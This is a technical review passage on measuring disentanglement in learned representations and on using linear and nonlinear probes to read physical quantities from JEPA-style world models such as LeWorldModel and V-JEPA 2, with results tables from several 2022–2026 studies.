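$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_{j}\frac{I(z_a;v_j)-I(z_b;v_j)}{H(v_j)}$$

The entropy $H(v_j)$ is the most that any coordinate could reveal, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

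Suppose the ball is at the left end of the track ($p=-1$) or the right end ($p=1$) and is red ($c=-1$) or blue ($c=1$), with all four combinations equally likely. If the encoder outputs $(p, c)$, the first coordinate reveals one bit about position and nothing about colour. If it outputs $(p+c,\; p-c)$, a first coordinate of 2 means a blue ball on the right, and −2 means a red ball on the left. Half the time, however, the coordinate is 0 and leaves both position and colour open. On average it reveals half a bit about each, and so does the second coordinate. With these amounts as importances, the matrices before and after mixing are

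$$R_{\text{before}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_{\text{after}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Before mixing, $D$ and MIG are both 1. After mixing, both are 0, because each row gives $D_i = 1 + 2\times 0.5\times\log_2 0.5 = 0$ and the gap for each factor is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Even mild mixing lowers the DCI score sharply, since a row of 0.9 and 0.1 would score only 0.53.

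The mixed encoder scores zero but has lost nothing, because half the sum of its outputs is still the position. A low score can therefore mean that the factors are mixed rather than missing, and only a probe can tell the two cases apart. Two more encoders show why the scores can disagree:

| Encoder output | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| $(p,\; c)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(p+c,\; p-c)$ | 0 | 0 |
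| $(p,\; c,\; p,\; c)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $(2p+c,\; \text{random noise})$ | 0 | 1 |

All four outputs determine the scene completely. In the third, every coordinate has a clear meaning, but each has a copy, so the best coordinate scores no higher than the second best. In the fourth, a single number stores both factors, which MIG does not penalize.

### Scores for a thousand coordinates

The autoencoders that Locatello and colleagues scored had ten coordinates, and most of the common scores agreed about them. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) applied the scores to BYOL and related methods, which match two views of an image without pushing other images away. These encoders had 1,000 coordinates, and the scores disagreed. On SmallNORB, a dataset of toys photographed from different angles and in different light, BYOL scored high on DCI but low on MIG.

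The study attributes this to the number of coordinates. The regression trees in DCI tend to rely on a few coordinates and ignore others that are equally informative, which makes the importance matrix look cleaner than it is. MIG has the problem with copies. Its score may also have been lower because the researchers first reduced BYOL's vectors to their ten directions of greatest variance, which can mix coordinates that were separate. Another common score, FactorVAE, was 61.4 out of 100 for an untrained network with 1,000 coordinates, close to the scores of many trained autoencoders with ten.

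The study therefore proposed its own score, MED, which keeps DCI's formula but fills the matrix with mutual information. It also computed a partial version using only the two or three coordinates most specific to each factor. The table gives both scores on a scale from 0 to 100. It includes SimSiam, a version of BYOL without a moving average, and the "best VAE", which is the highest-scoring variational autoencoder for each data set.

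| Model and coordinates scored | dSprites | Shapes3D | Cars3D | SmallNORB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best small VAE, all | 35.8 | 56.1 | 33.0 | 25.9 | 4.7 |
| SimSiam, all 1,000 | 26.5 | 12.3 | 10.4 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| BYOL, all 1,000 | 31.3 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Best 1,000-coordinate VAE, subset | 16.6 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 23.0 | 5.0 |
| SimSiam, subset | 39.1 | 30.0 | 32.7 | 28.4 | 7.2 |
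| BYOL, subset | 53.7 | 19.7 | 31.8 | 25.7 | 6.8 |

As a whole, the BYOL and SimSiam vectors were not disentangled, although they came fairly close to the best VAE on dSprites, a set of simple white shapes. Some of BYOL's coordinates there carried one factor, some several and some none. When a shape moved sideways and nothing else changed, exactly two of the ten selected coordinates varied strongly.

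Selecting the best few coordinates out of 1,000 raises any model's score, so the fair comparison for BYOL is with the VAEs of the same size, which went through the same selection. BYOL beat them on four of the five data sets, but VAEs train badly at that size. The selection also uses the true factors, so someone without labels would not know which coordinates to look at.

The clearest failure was on CelebA, the only set of photographs of real people, where no method reached a score of 8 even after selection. On dSprites, BYOL spread orientation over several coordinates, partly because orientation is ambiguous when a shape such as a square looks the same after half a turn. On Shapes3D, which consists of rendered scenes of a coloured object in a room, some coordinates responded to both wall colour and object size. Three of its six factors are colours, and BYOL's training randomly changes colours,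 which may have contributed to its low score.

BYOL's partial success is consistent with the argument that the loss does not determine how the representation is rotated. Every layer of this encoder, including the last, set negative numbers to zero, which can favour some axes over others.

The older scores remain in use despite these problems. LatentVerse, a toolkit for biomedical data, reports both DCI and MIG (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026, *Latent Verse*). Anyone comparing these scores between encoders should check that the encoders have similar numbers of coordinates.

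### Disentanglement without coordinates

The most direct comparison that includes a JEPA uses a different definition of disentanglement. Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, trained small nonlinear probes to predict the average hue, saturation and brightness of ImageNet photographs from frozen vectors. They then changed one of these properties in the photographs and measured how much the probe's error on another property changed. If changing saturation doesn't affect the error on hue, the encoder counts as disentangling hue from saturation.

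By this measure, DINO did well on all the colour properties, while I-JEPA did poorly, with large changes in error for most pairs. The results were sometimes asymmetrical. In SimCLR, a contrastive model, changing the brightness disturbed the reading of saturation, but the reverse effect was small.

This test does not measure individual coordinates. A probe for position on the mixed encoder $(p+c,\; p-c)$ adds the two numbers, so a change of colour cancels out. The encoder would get a perfect result here and zero on DCI. Because a probe can undo any rotation, rotated axes do not explain I-JEPA's poor result. The result means that a probe trained on ordinary photographs gives wrong readings of one colour property when another changes, which is a practical concern for anyone building a guardrail on such a probe.

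The training objective could be the cause, but the comparison doesn't separate it from architecture. Plachouras and colleagues list DINO with a convolutional network and I-JEPA with a vision transformer, and a transformer trained on labels also did poorly. Strong shifts also produce photographs unlike those the probes were trained on, and a picture with no saturation has no hue to predict. An encoder that ignored colour would pass the test because its vectors would not change with the shifts. This probably doesn't explain DINO's result, since colours could be predicted from its vectors comparatively well.

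### Do separate training runs agree?

Two runs can end with different axes and still arrange the same scenes in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested this with pairs of I-JEPA-style models that shared no weights or training signal and received different inputs. On SmallNORB, one model received images of each toy from 0 degrees and the other from 160 degrees. On nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, one model received images from the front camera and the other from the rear or side camera. On ImageNet-1k, the two models received photographs with different distortions.

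After training, the team collected pairs of images that showed the same state, such as frames from two cameras at the same moment. They fitted one matrix $W$ to translate the first model's vectors into the second's:

$$W^\star=\arg\min_W \sum_n \big\|z_n^{(2)}-W z_n^{(1)}\big\|_2^2$$

They then tested the translation on pairs not used to fit it. The second column below gives the share of variance the translation explained. The third gives the rank correlation between distances in the two spaces, and the last gives the overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours in one space and in the other.

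| Pair of models | $R^2$ | Distances | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB, 0 and 160 degrees | 0.891 | 0.872 | 73% |
| nuScenes, front and rear | 0.852 | 0.821 | 66% |
| nuScenes, front and side | 0.838 | 0.804 | 64% |
| ImageNet-1k, two sets of distortions | 0.873 | 0.846 | 69% |
| Control: patches shuffled | 0.720 | 0.540 | 31% |
| Control: pixels shuffled | 0.616 | 0.280 | 14% |

On SmallNORB, $W$ stretched no direction more than 1.68 times as much as any other, so it was fairly close to a rotation. One would expect such a difference if both models had learned the same structure and the loss had not determined the axes. The result depended on correct pairing, since $R^2$ fell to 0.692 when 30 percent of the pairs were mismatched.

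The controls show that $R^2$ alone is an easy measure to score well on. Models trained on images with shuffled pixels, in which no toy is recognizable, still reached 0.616. The overlap between neighbours separates models trained on real images from those trained on shuffled ones much more clearly.

The ImageNet result is uncertain because a comparison of training methods in the same paper gives the JEPA pair an $R^2$ of 0.489 on ImageNet-1k, not 0.873. The JEPA ranks first in that comparison, ahead of SimCLR at 0.437 and a masked autoencoder at 0.409, but the entries for DINO and iBOT are identical on all four measures, which suggests an error. Methods other than latent prediction also produce agreement between runs. On SmallNORB, the contrastive method MoCo v3 reached 0.987 and a masked autoencoder 0.882.

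Zhang and colleagues also used $W$ to move a linear probe from one model to the other without retraining it. The probe was 51.70 percent accurate with translation and 49.59 percent accurate without it. If the two models had unrelated axes, an untranslated probe should have been little better than guessing. The small gain is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that $W$ is an essential translation between two coordinate systems.

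In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the broader Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different models converge as the models and their training data grow. Later results support it only in part. Zhang and colleagues found that a small transformer's vectors matched those of larger ones less well as the size gap grew, with an $R^2$ of 0.814 for the next size up and 0.742 for the one after. This does not refute the hypothesis, because one model in each pair was still small. Plachouras and colleagues found that larger ResNet classifiers were less stable under image compression, while larger DINO models were more stable. Growth did not make these two families behave alike in this test, though their vectors may have converged in other ways.

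### The same representation or the true one

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, give names to the two things that such comparisons can easily confuse. A model is statistically identifiable if every optimum of its loss gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation $h$ such as a rotation and a small error $\epsilon$. It is structurally identifiable if every optimum gives the true factors $u$, again up to $h$ and $\epsilon$:

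$$\text{statistical: } \|f_\theta-h\circ f_{\theta'}\|\le\epsilon, \qquad \text{structural: } \|h\circ f_\theta-u\|\le\epsilon$$

Here $f_\theta$ and $f_{\theta'}$ are the encoders from two optimal runs. If both recover the true factors, they must resemble each other, but they can also resemble each other without recovering those factors. For example, two JEPAs trained on the moving dot in front of a fixed background could both encode only the background, and their representations would then agree almost perfectly without containing the dot's position.

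Two encoders can capture the same correct factors and still have axes that a person can't interpret. If both output $(p+c,\; p-c)$, the map between them is exact, but DCI is zero for each. A linear $W$ with a high $R^2$ is evidence that the runs share a geometry, meaning similar distances and neighbours up to some stretching. This doesn't imply that a person can read either model's coordinates, or that individual features extracted after training recur from run to run.

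Nelson and colleagues proved that some models are nearly statistically identifiable without making strong assumptions about the world. In an autoencoder, for example, the images fix what the decoder has to output. If the decoder also roughly preserves small distances, two optimal encoders can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift, plus a distortion of at most

$$\epsilon=c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2}$$

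where $c$ and $\Delta$ are constants and $1+L$ bounds how much the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances. Because of the square root, even a stretch of 1 percent allows a distortion of 0.14 times the constants. The proof does not carry over directly to a JEPA, whose predictor outputs vectors that the same training run has defined, so no outside data fix them.

### Looking for axes after training

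If a representation differs only by a rotation from one with readable axes, linear ICA might find that rotation after training. Nelson and colleagues first whiten the vectors, then rotate them until the coordinates look as independent as possible. This procedure needs no labels and leaves the encoder unchanged.

They first tested whether ICA finds the same axes in separately trained models. For two ResNet-18 image classifiers, they reordered the coordinates and flipped signs to match them as well as possible. The average distance between the two models' vectors for the same image was then 0.382 of the latent space's diameter. The best rotation, fitted with paired vectors, reduced this distance to 0.206. Applying ICA to each model separately and then matching the same way reduced it to 0.312, which is 40 percent of the fitted rotation's improvement. The corresponding figure was 25 percent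 for a pair of small language models and nearly 60 percent for masked autoencoders. The axes ICA finds therefore partly recur between runs.

A second test used plain autoencoders and four image datasets with known factors to check whether the axes matched those factors. Its score is modularity, which, like DCI's disentanglement, measures whether each coordinate carries only one factor.

| Modularity | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
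|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| β-VAE, trained to disentangle | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

On Shapes3D, the vectors carried 0.99 of the information about the factors both before and after ICA, so the original low score came entirely from mixing. ICA hardly helped on MPI3D, the only one of the four sets made of real photographs, which show a robotic arm. The researchers used the true factors to choose the training settings, so the table shows the best the method can achieve.

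ICA can be useful even when nobody knows the true factors. Nelson and colleagues applied it to the vectors a masked autoencoder produced from microscope images of cells. Differences between laboratory plates can hide biological effects in these images. They trained decision trees, which examine one coordinate at a time, to recognize cells with an altered gene on plates the trees had not seen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score for the gene EIF3H was 0.682 with the original vectors. It rose to 0.724 with whitening, 0.725 with whitening followed by a random rotation, and 0.749 with ICA.

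None of these experiments used a JEPA. ICA could not separate the components of embeddings that matched SIGReg's Gaussian target, but I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 have no such target. The LeJEPA encoder's vectors, before the projector, are far from Gaussian. ICA might therefore find components in them, but whether these would be the true factors is untested.

Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, extends the idea to encoders that no single rotation can untangle. Riemannian ICA looks for axes around one data point at a time. If the factors are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum with one term per factor, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. The method computes the matrix of second derivatives at the chosen point and turns the axes until that matrix is diagonal. It measures small changes in the data by how far they move the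 encoder's vector. This can make the space curved, so the matrix includes a correction:

$$\mathcal D=\nabla^2\log\rho-\tfrac13\,\mathrm{Ric}$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the data in this space, and Ric is the space's Ricci curvature, which describes how volumes differ from those in flat space.

In simulations with about 32 factors on four kinds of space, including spheres and flat tori, the recovered factors had a correlation of 1.00 with the true ones. Linear ICA scored between 0.38 and 0.99, depending on the coordinates used for the data. Cunningham generated the data from the model the method assumes and gave the method the exact density. Applying the method to a pretrained encoder would require third derivatives through the whole network and a formula for the density of natural images, and Cunningham considers the required computation prohibitive for now.

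If an encoder met SIGReg's target exactly, more computing power would not help identify its axes. The axes are unique only if the diagonal entries of the matrix differ, and for an isotropic Gaussian they are all equal.

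## Reading objects and physical quantities with probes

Researchers use probes to test whether an encoder's vectors contain information such as the position of an object or the speed of a joint. A probe can combine coordinates, so it works however the encoder's axes are oriented. Probe scores are easy to misread because an encoder with random weights can also score well.

### How a probe study works

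Researchers start with frames whose true values they know, usually from a simulator. They fit the probe to the vectors of some frames and test it on others. Zhu and colleagues, for example, used 50,000 vectors for fitting and 5,000 for testing. Their linear probe was ridge regression, which predicts a value from a weighted sum of the coordinates and is fitted with a small penalty on large weights. Their flexible probe was a small neural network (an MLP) with 256 hidden units. The test vectors should come from different episodes than the fitting vectors, since neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical.

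The usual score is $R^2$. If $y_i$ is the true value for test frame $i$, $\hat y_i$ the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ the average of the true values, then

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

A perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an $R^2$ of 0. A negative score means the predictions are worse than that guess. Some papers instead report the correlation $r$ between predictions and true values, which ignores errors of scale and offset. It also makes results look better, since an $r$ of 0.9 corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most 0.81.

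Maes and colleagues published an example of the second problem, in which they fitted a linear probe for an agent's location to DINO-WM, a world model built on frozen DINOv2 vectors. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with the true location but a mean squared error of 1.888. The paper's other results suggest that the researchers scaled the true values to a variance of 1, in which case the predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average, which would give an error of about 1.

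Linear and flexible probes test for different things. Suppose an encoder represents the ball on the track as $(p,\; pc)$, where the position $p$ and colour $c$ are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. The colour is uncorrelated with both outputs, so a linear probe for colour has an $R^2$ of 0. A flexible probe can learn to divide the second output by the first, which gives the colour unless $p$ is close to 0. A good score from a linear probe therefore shows that a quantity varies steadily along one direction of the latent space, which a good score from a flexible probe does not show.

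Linear and MLP probes can rank models differently. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) trains a variant of LeWorldModel to predict the effects of action sequences of different lengths. A linear probe predicted a block's angle less accurately from the variant's vectors than from the original model's, but an MLP probe predicted it more accurately. *Sub-JEPA* (2026), which changes the regularizer, also did slightly worse than LeWorldModel on this angle with a linear probe, but it matched or beat LeWorldModel on most other measures.

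Scores also depend on how much data the probe gets. *PhyLatent* (2026) fitted ridge regression to LeWorldModel vectors from a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The encoder stayed the same, but $R^2$ fell from 0.744 when the probe was fitted on all the training data to 0.268 when it was fitted on 1 percent of it (at most 84 vectors).

### Positions, angles and speeds in LeWorldModel

The best-known favourable results come from Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block around a flat surface. Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with DINO-WM and PLDM. PLDM is another JEPA trained from scratch, and its loss builds on VICReg. Each cell gives the correlation for a linear probe, then for an MLP probe.

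| | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent location | 0.974 / 0.998 | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.977 / 0.999 |
| Block location | 0.986 / 0.999 | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.999 |
| Block angle | 0.902 / 0.990 | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.979 / 0.995 |

LeWorldModel beat PLDM on every measure and came close to DINO-WM, whose encoder had trained on about 124 million images. The linear probe's result for the angle corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.81, and the MLP probe's to about 0.98, so the vectors contain the angle but encode it partly nonlinearly.

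On the cube task, the results were much more uneven. A linear probe read the cube's position from LeWorldModel with a correlation of 0.997 and the position of the arm's tip with 0.991. For the cube's rotation about the vertical axis, the correlation was only 0.062 with a linear probe and 0.164 with an MLP. The images may explain some of this failure, because a plain cube, unlike a T-shaped block, looks the same after a quarter turn. But the correlations were also low for the rotation of the arm's tip, at 0.124 with the linear probe and 0.213 with the MLP.

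Joint velocity was also hard to read, at 0.095 with a linear probe and 0.386 with an MLP. LeWorldModel's encoder processes one frame at a time, and a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this explanation on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe fitted to shuffled targets. LeWorldModel's velocity error was about 10 percent with three frames of context, but about 130 percent with one frame, which is worse than the control. Across three world models and three simple tasks, the error was usually below 7 percent for positions and ranged from 3 to 22 percent for velocities.

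Good probe scores did not guarantee good planning. In a simple two-room navigation task, linear probes read the agent's position from both LeWorldModel and PLDM with a correlation of 0.996, but planning with PLDM reached the goal more often.

### Recognizing impossible events

V-JEPA 2 and related models train on natural video, which has no labels for objects' true positions and masses. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) instead trained probes to distinguish physically possible clips from impossible ones, such as clips in which an object vanishes. They compared the V-JEPA family with VideoMAE, which reconstructs hidden pixels, and LTX-Video, which generates video by removing noise step by step.

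The probes were tested on two collections of clips, IntPhys2 and MVP. Each IntPhys2 scene has two physically possible clips and two impossible ones, and a probe gets credit only if it rates both possible clips above both impossible ones. Random ratings would achieve this in 1 of 6 scenes, or 16.7 percent. MVP consists of pairs of similar clips with opposite answers, and a probe has to classify both correctly. Random guessing would do this for 25 percent of pairs.

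The linear probe and the MLP received the average of a clip's patch vectors, while an attentive probe, a small transformer, received the whole sequence of vectors. The table gives the percentage correct at the best layer for each model and probe.

| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, MLP | IntPhys2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, MLP | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
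| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

On MVP, the choice of probe mattered more than the choice of model. Changing the probe but not the encoder raised V-JEPA 2's score from 47.9 to 94.4 percent. The three V-JEPA models led on MVP with the attentive probe, while VideoMAE led on IntPhys2. The IntPhys2 ranking is unreliable because the test set has only 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's score had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs. When Punzo and colleagues compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE encoders of the same size, most differences were not statistically significant, but one significant difference favoured V-JEPA on MVP. The models still differed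 in their training data, so the comparison doesn't show that latent prediction caused this advantage.

In V-JEPA 2, the information was easier to read from later layers. The MLP's score on MVP rose from 51.6 percent a quarter of the way through the model to 86.3 percent at the last layer. Its score on IntPhys2 rose from 16 percent, which is chance level, at the same early depth to 54.2 percent three-quarters of the way through. VideoMAE was broadly similar but with smaller gains, while in LTX-Video the information was easiest to read around the middle. Punzo and colleagues sampled only four depths per model, so they could not identify the exact layer at which the information appears.

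They also ran three controls. Repeating a single frame throughout the clip cut the attentive probe's score for V-JEPA 2 on MVP by 72.5 points, and shuffling the frames cut it by 29.6. The probe therefore relied on change over time, and partly on the order of the frames. On IntPhys2, however, shuffling did not change the attentive probe's score for V-JEPA 2.1, so that score did not depend on the order of events. When they retrained the attentive probe with random labels, V-JEPA 2's score on MVP dropped from 94.0 to 8.8 percent, which rules out the probe being flexible enough to score well on any labels.

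None of the controls used an untrained encoder. The random-label test breaks the link between the clips and their labels, so it can't show whether pretraining made that link easier to read.

### A floor and a ceiling

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows why probe scores need to be compared with those of an untrained network. The paper trained world models on recordings of real robots and used linear probes to read the contact force at the robot's wrist. A JEPA that received the force sensor as an input and also had to predict its future values scored an $R^2$ of 0.88, but the same network with its initial random weights scored 0.91, because the random layers passed the sensor reading along. When the model received the sensor but predicted only latent vectors, training made the force unreadable for the probe, and $R^2$ fell to −0.16.

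Comparing a probe's score with a ceiling is also useful, because a low score may mean that the data contain little information about the quantity. In a simulation by Tan and colleagues, a finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, stiffness and drag. A separate network, trained to estimate these properties directly from the raw sensor sequences, provides a ceiling. On short sequences that included contact, it reached an $R^2$ of 0.78 for stiffness and 0.41 for drag. Linear probes on the model that received and predicted all the sensors scored 0.50 for stiffness and 0.12 for drag. The low score for drag therefore came partly from the sequences, in which objects rarely glide freely. The gap between 0.12 and 0.41 shows that the probe missed information the sensor data contained, though a more flexible probe might have found it.

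### A pre-registered test on fluid flow

*Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) is one of the most carefully controlled probe studies of a JEPA. The data were simulations of a two-dimensional fluid whose swirls gradually die out. Modgil wrote the hypotheses, pass marks and analysis code in advance and opened each test set only once.

Study 1 tested whether a JEPA organizes its latent space around physical quantities of the flow. It compared six models with the same small convolutional encoder, each run with three random seeds. The main JEPA predicted a grid of latent vectors for a later frame from two earlier ones, using a moving-average target encoder and VICReg's variance and covariance terms. The pooled JEPA predicted only the average of that grid. The non-physical JEPA was trained on fields that started the same but evolved under made-up linear rules instead of the laws of fluids.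 The static model had no information about change over time and used VICReg to match shifted, rotated or mirrored copies of a single frame. The pixel predictor output the future velocity field directly, and the untrained network kept its random starting weights.

The first criterion covered five quantities: enstrophy (the overall strength of the swirling), palinstrophy (how sharply the swirling varies from place to place), the number of vortices, the share of the area where rotation dominates, and dissipation (the rate at which the flow loses energy). For a quantity to count, a linear probe on the JEPA had to either beat one on the untrained network by at least 0.20 in $R^2$ or halve the unexplained variance, and the gain had to be statistically distinguishable from zero. At least three quantities had to count, including the rotation-dominated area, so that the JEPA could not pass on measures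 of strength alone. Modgil also removed the effect of elapsed time from these scores, because the flow weakens steadily and a vector that encoded only the time would otherwise get credit.

The second criterion concerned the fluid's viscosity, which no single frame shows directly. A probe on two successive frames had to reach an $R^2$ of 0.6 and exceed the untrained network's score by 0.3. The third criterion tested how prominent enstrophy was in the latent space. Without friction, a flow's enstrophy stays constant, so Modgil searched without labels for the three latent directions that varied least within a simulation relative to their variation between simulations. The best of the three had to have a correlation with enstrophy of at least 0.8, and at least 0.1 higher than in the untrained network. The untrained network's correlation also had to stay below 0.8.

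| | Untrained | JEPA | Pooled JEPA | Non-physical JEPA | Static | Pixel predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enstrophy, $R^2$ | 0.727 | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.956 | 0.973 | 0.890 |
| Palinstrophy, $R^2$ | 0.437 | 0.746 | 0.665 | 0.802 | 0.900 | 0.733 |
| Number of vortices, $R^2$ | 0.531 | 0.752 | 0.637 | 0.789 | 0.842 | 0.521 |
| Rotation-dominated area, $R^2$ | 0.456 | 0.507 | 0.423 | 0.504 | 0.673 | 0.270 |
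| Dissipation, $R^2$ | 0.134 | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.178 | 0.191 | 0.156 |
| Viscosity, $R^2$ | 0.481 | 0.457 | 0.317 | 0.522 | 0.699 | 0.710 |
| Prominence of enstrophy, correlation | 0.514 | 0.356 | 0.431 | 0.470 | 0.486 | 0.821 |

The JEPA failed all three criteria. It gained enough on enstrophy, palinstrophy and the number of vortices, but not on rotation-dominated area, which was mandatory. The gain on the number of vortices was also doubtful. It fell to 0.176 when Modgil averaged the vectors over small shifts of the input, so part of it came from tolerance to shifts. The JEPA scored below the untrained network on viscosity and prominence.

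Training made some quantities easier to read, with the probe's score for enstrophy rising from 0.727 to 0.930. But the JEPA trained on made-up dynamics did significantly better than the one trained on real dynamics on enstrophy, palinstrophy and the number of vortices. The static model was best on all five quantities of the first criterion and was the only model to pass it. The gains therefore don't require training on real fluid dynamics, or on any change over time, so the 0.930 alone isn't evidence that the JEPA learned fluid physics.

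The comparisons aren't perfectly even. The made-up dynamics changed more slowly from frame to frame, which made prediction easier, and the static model, unlike the JEPAs, had the advantage of training on shifted and mirrored copies. The JEPA's loss was also still falling slowly when training stopped. Without the strict condition of a mandatory quantity, the JEPA's result would have been "partially supported", but the non-physical JEPA would then have passed the first criterion too.

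### More readable but less prominent

The pixel predictor was the only model in Study 1 to pass the prominence criterion. Modgil followed this up in Study 2 with autoencoders, which reconstruct the current frame instead of predicting a future one. One version output the velocity field and another the vorticity field, which gives the local rotation. Modgil trained each version with and without VICReg's variance and covariance terms, using new random seeds, and tested them on new data.

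| Autoencoder | Prominence of enstrophy | Enstrophy, $R^2$ | Palinstrophy, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity, plain | 0.860 | 0.862 | 0.700 |
| Velocity, with VICReg | 0.522 | 0.933 | 0.799 |
| Vorticity, plain | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.694 |
| Vorticity, with VICReg | 0.650 | 0.955 | 0.912 |

The first hypothesis, that reconstructing the field makes enstrophy prominent, held for both plain autoencoders. The untrained network reached a prominence of only 0.380. The second hypothesis was that VICReg would lower prominence by at least 0.20 in both. Prominence fell by 0.338 for velocity but only 0.149 for vorticity, so the overall verdict was "partially supported". With the seeds from Modgil's earlier exploratory work, the test would have passed on the same data, so a result like this can depend heavily on a few training runs.

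Two secondary hypotheses held. The field an autoencoder outputs affected whether its most enstrophy-like direction tracked enstrophy alone or also partly tracked energy. Adding VICReg to the pixel predictor lowered the predictor's prominence by 0.315, about two-thirds of the gap between it and a comparable JEPA. This suggests that the JEPA's low prominence in Study 1 came partly from its regularizer. Modgil could not test that directly, because a JEPA without the regularizer collapses.

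In both autoencoders, VICReg made enstrophy easier to read with a probe but harder to find without labels. The regularizer may have kept the information but spread it over more directions, which would fit the earlier argument that whitening evens out the strength of features. But VICReg also made the drawings about 25 times less accurate, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the lower accuracy from that of a change in the latent geometry. In the pixel predictor, VICReg also made enstrophy less prominent, but it slightly lowered the probe scores instead of raising them.

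One author ran both studies, using one simulator, 64-by-64-pixel grids and small encoders. The confidence intervals cover variation between simulations but not between training runs. The studies show that a probe can score well without the encoder having learned physics, but they don't show that larger JEPAs such as V-JEPA 2 fail to learn physics.

### Scenes in which every encoder looks good

*CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 itself on a task that cannot be solved from any single image. A puck hits a box of unknown mass and friction twice, at known speeds, and the encoder receives video of both full slides. The third clip stops at the moment of impact, and a linear probe must predict how far the box will slide. Predicting from the puck's speed alone gives an $R^2$ of about 0.52.

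In a clean scene with a fixed camera, adding the first two clips raised $R^2$ to at least 0.977 for every representation tested. The gain disappeared when Mehta and Baviskar swapped in clips of a different box, so the probe was using evidence about the right object. But the test didn't distinguish between the encoders, because with a fixed camera the distance a box slides corresponds to a fixed pattern of pixels, which almost any encoder preserves.

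They then changed the camera position, lighting, floor colour and two background objects from clip to clip. The table's last column shows how far the box typically missed a target by when the probe set the speed of the push.

| Representation | $R^2$, clean scene | $R^2$, varied scene | Miss, varied scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 4.0 mm |
| Frame differences | 0.996 | 0.944 | 5.7 mm |
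| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 | 7.1 mm |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 | 8.5 mm |
| VC-1 | 0.985 | 0.712 | 13.2 mm |
| R3M | 0.990 | 0.703 | 12.7 mm |
| DINOv2 | 0.980 | 0.673 | 13.5 mm |
| Untrained transformer | 0.977 | 0.476 | 19.6 mm |

V-JEPA 2's result in the varied scene is good evidence that an object's motion can still be read from the model's vectors when the viewpoint changes. An untrained transformer lost this ability completely, and VC-1, R3M and DINOv2, which encode one frame at a time, lost most of their advantage. Still, subtracting successive frames, which involves no learning, came second. Mehta and Baviskar suspect that the camera moved too little to make that method fail. VideoMAE also did well, so training on video may matter more than predicting latent vectors.

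Probes for mass and friction gave a different ranking. When the team averaged the vectors of a clip's frames, a probe read friction from the untrained transformer with an $R^2$ of 0.361, slightly below VC-1's 0.390. When they joined the vectors end to end instead, the untrained transformer scored 0.672, above VC-1's 0.633, but its predictions of the slide did not improve.

Mehta and Baviskar recommend comparing the best model with raw pixels and a random network before ranking any encoders. They also suggest running the simulator without a model to check that the property under test affects the outcome. In one of their earlier benchmarks, the property had no measurable effect in 13 of 20 combinations of task and property.

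The LeWorldModel tables for Push-T do not include raw pixels or an untrained encoder for comparison. Push-T has a fixed view and a plain background, so a correlation of 0.974 for the agent's location may be weak evidence of what training contributed. The block's angle is more informative because its correlations ranged from 0.745 to 0.979 across the three trained models.

### What a probe can establish

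If a probe scores well on new episodes, the vectors contain the quantity in a form that this kind of probe can read, for data like the test data. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one can show that training made the quantity more readable. To attribute the gain to latent prediction or to real dynamics, researchers also need to compare models that differ only in that respect, as in Modgil's first study.

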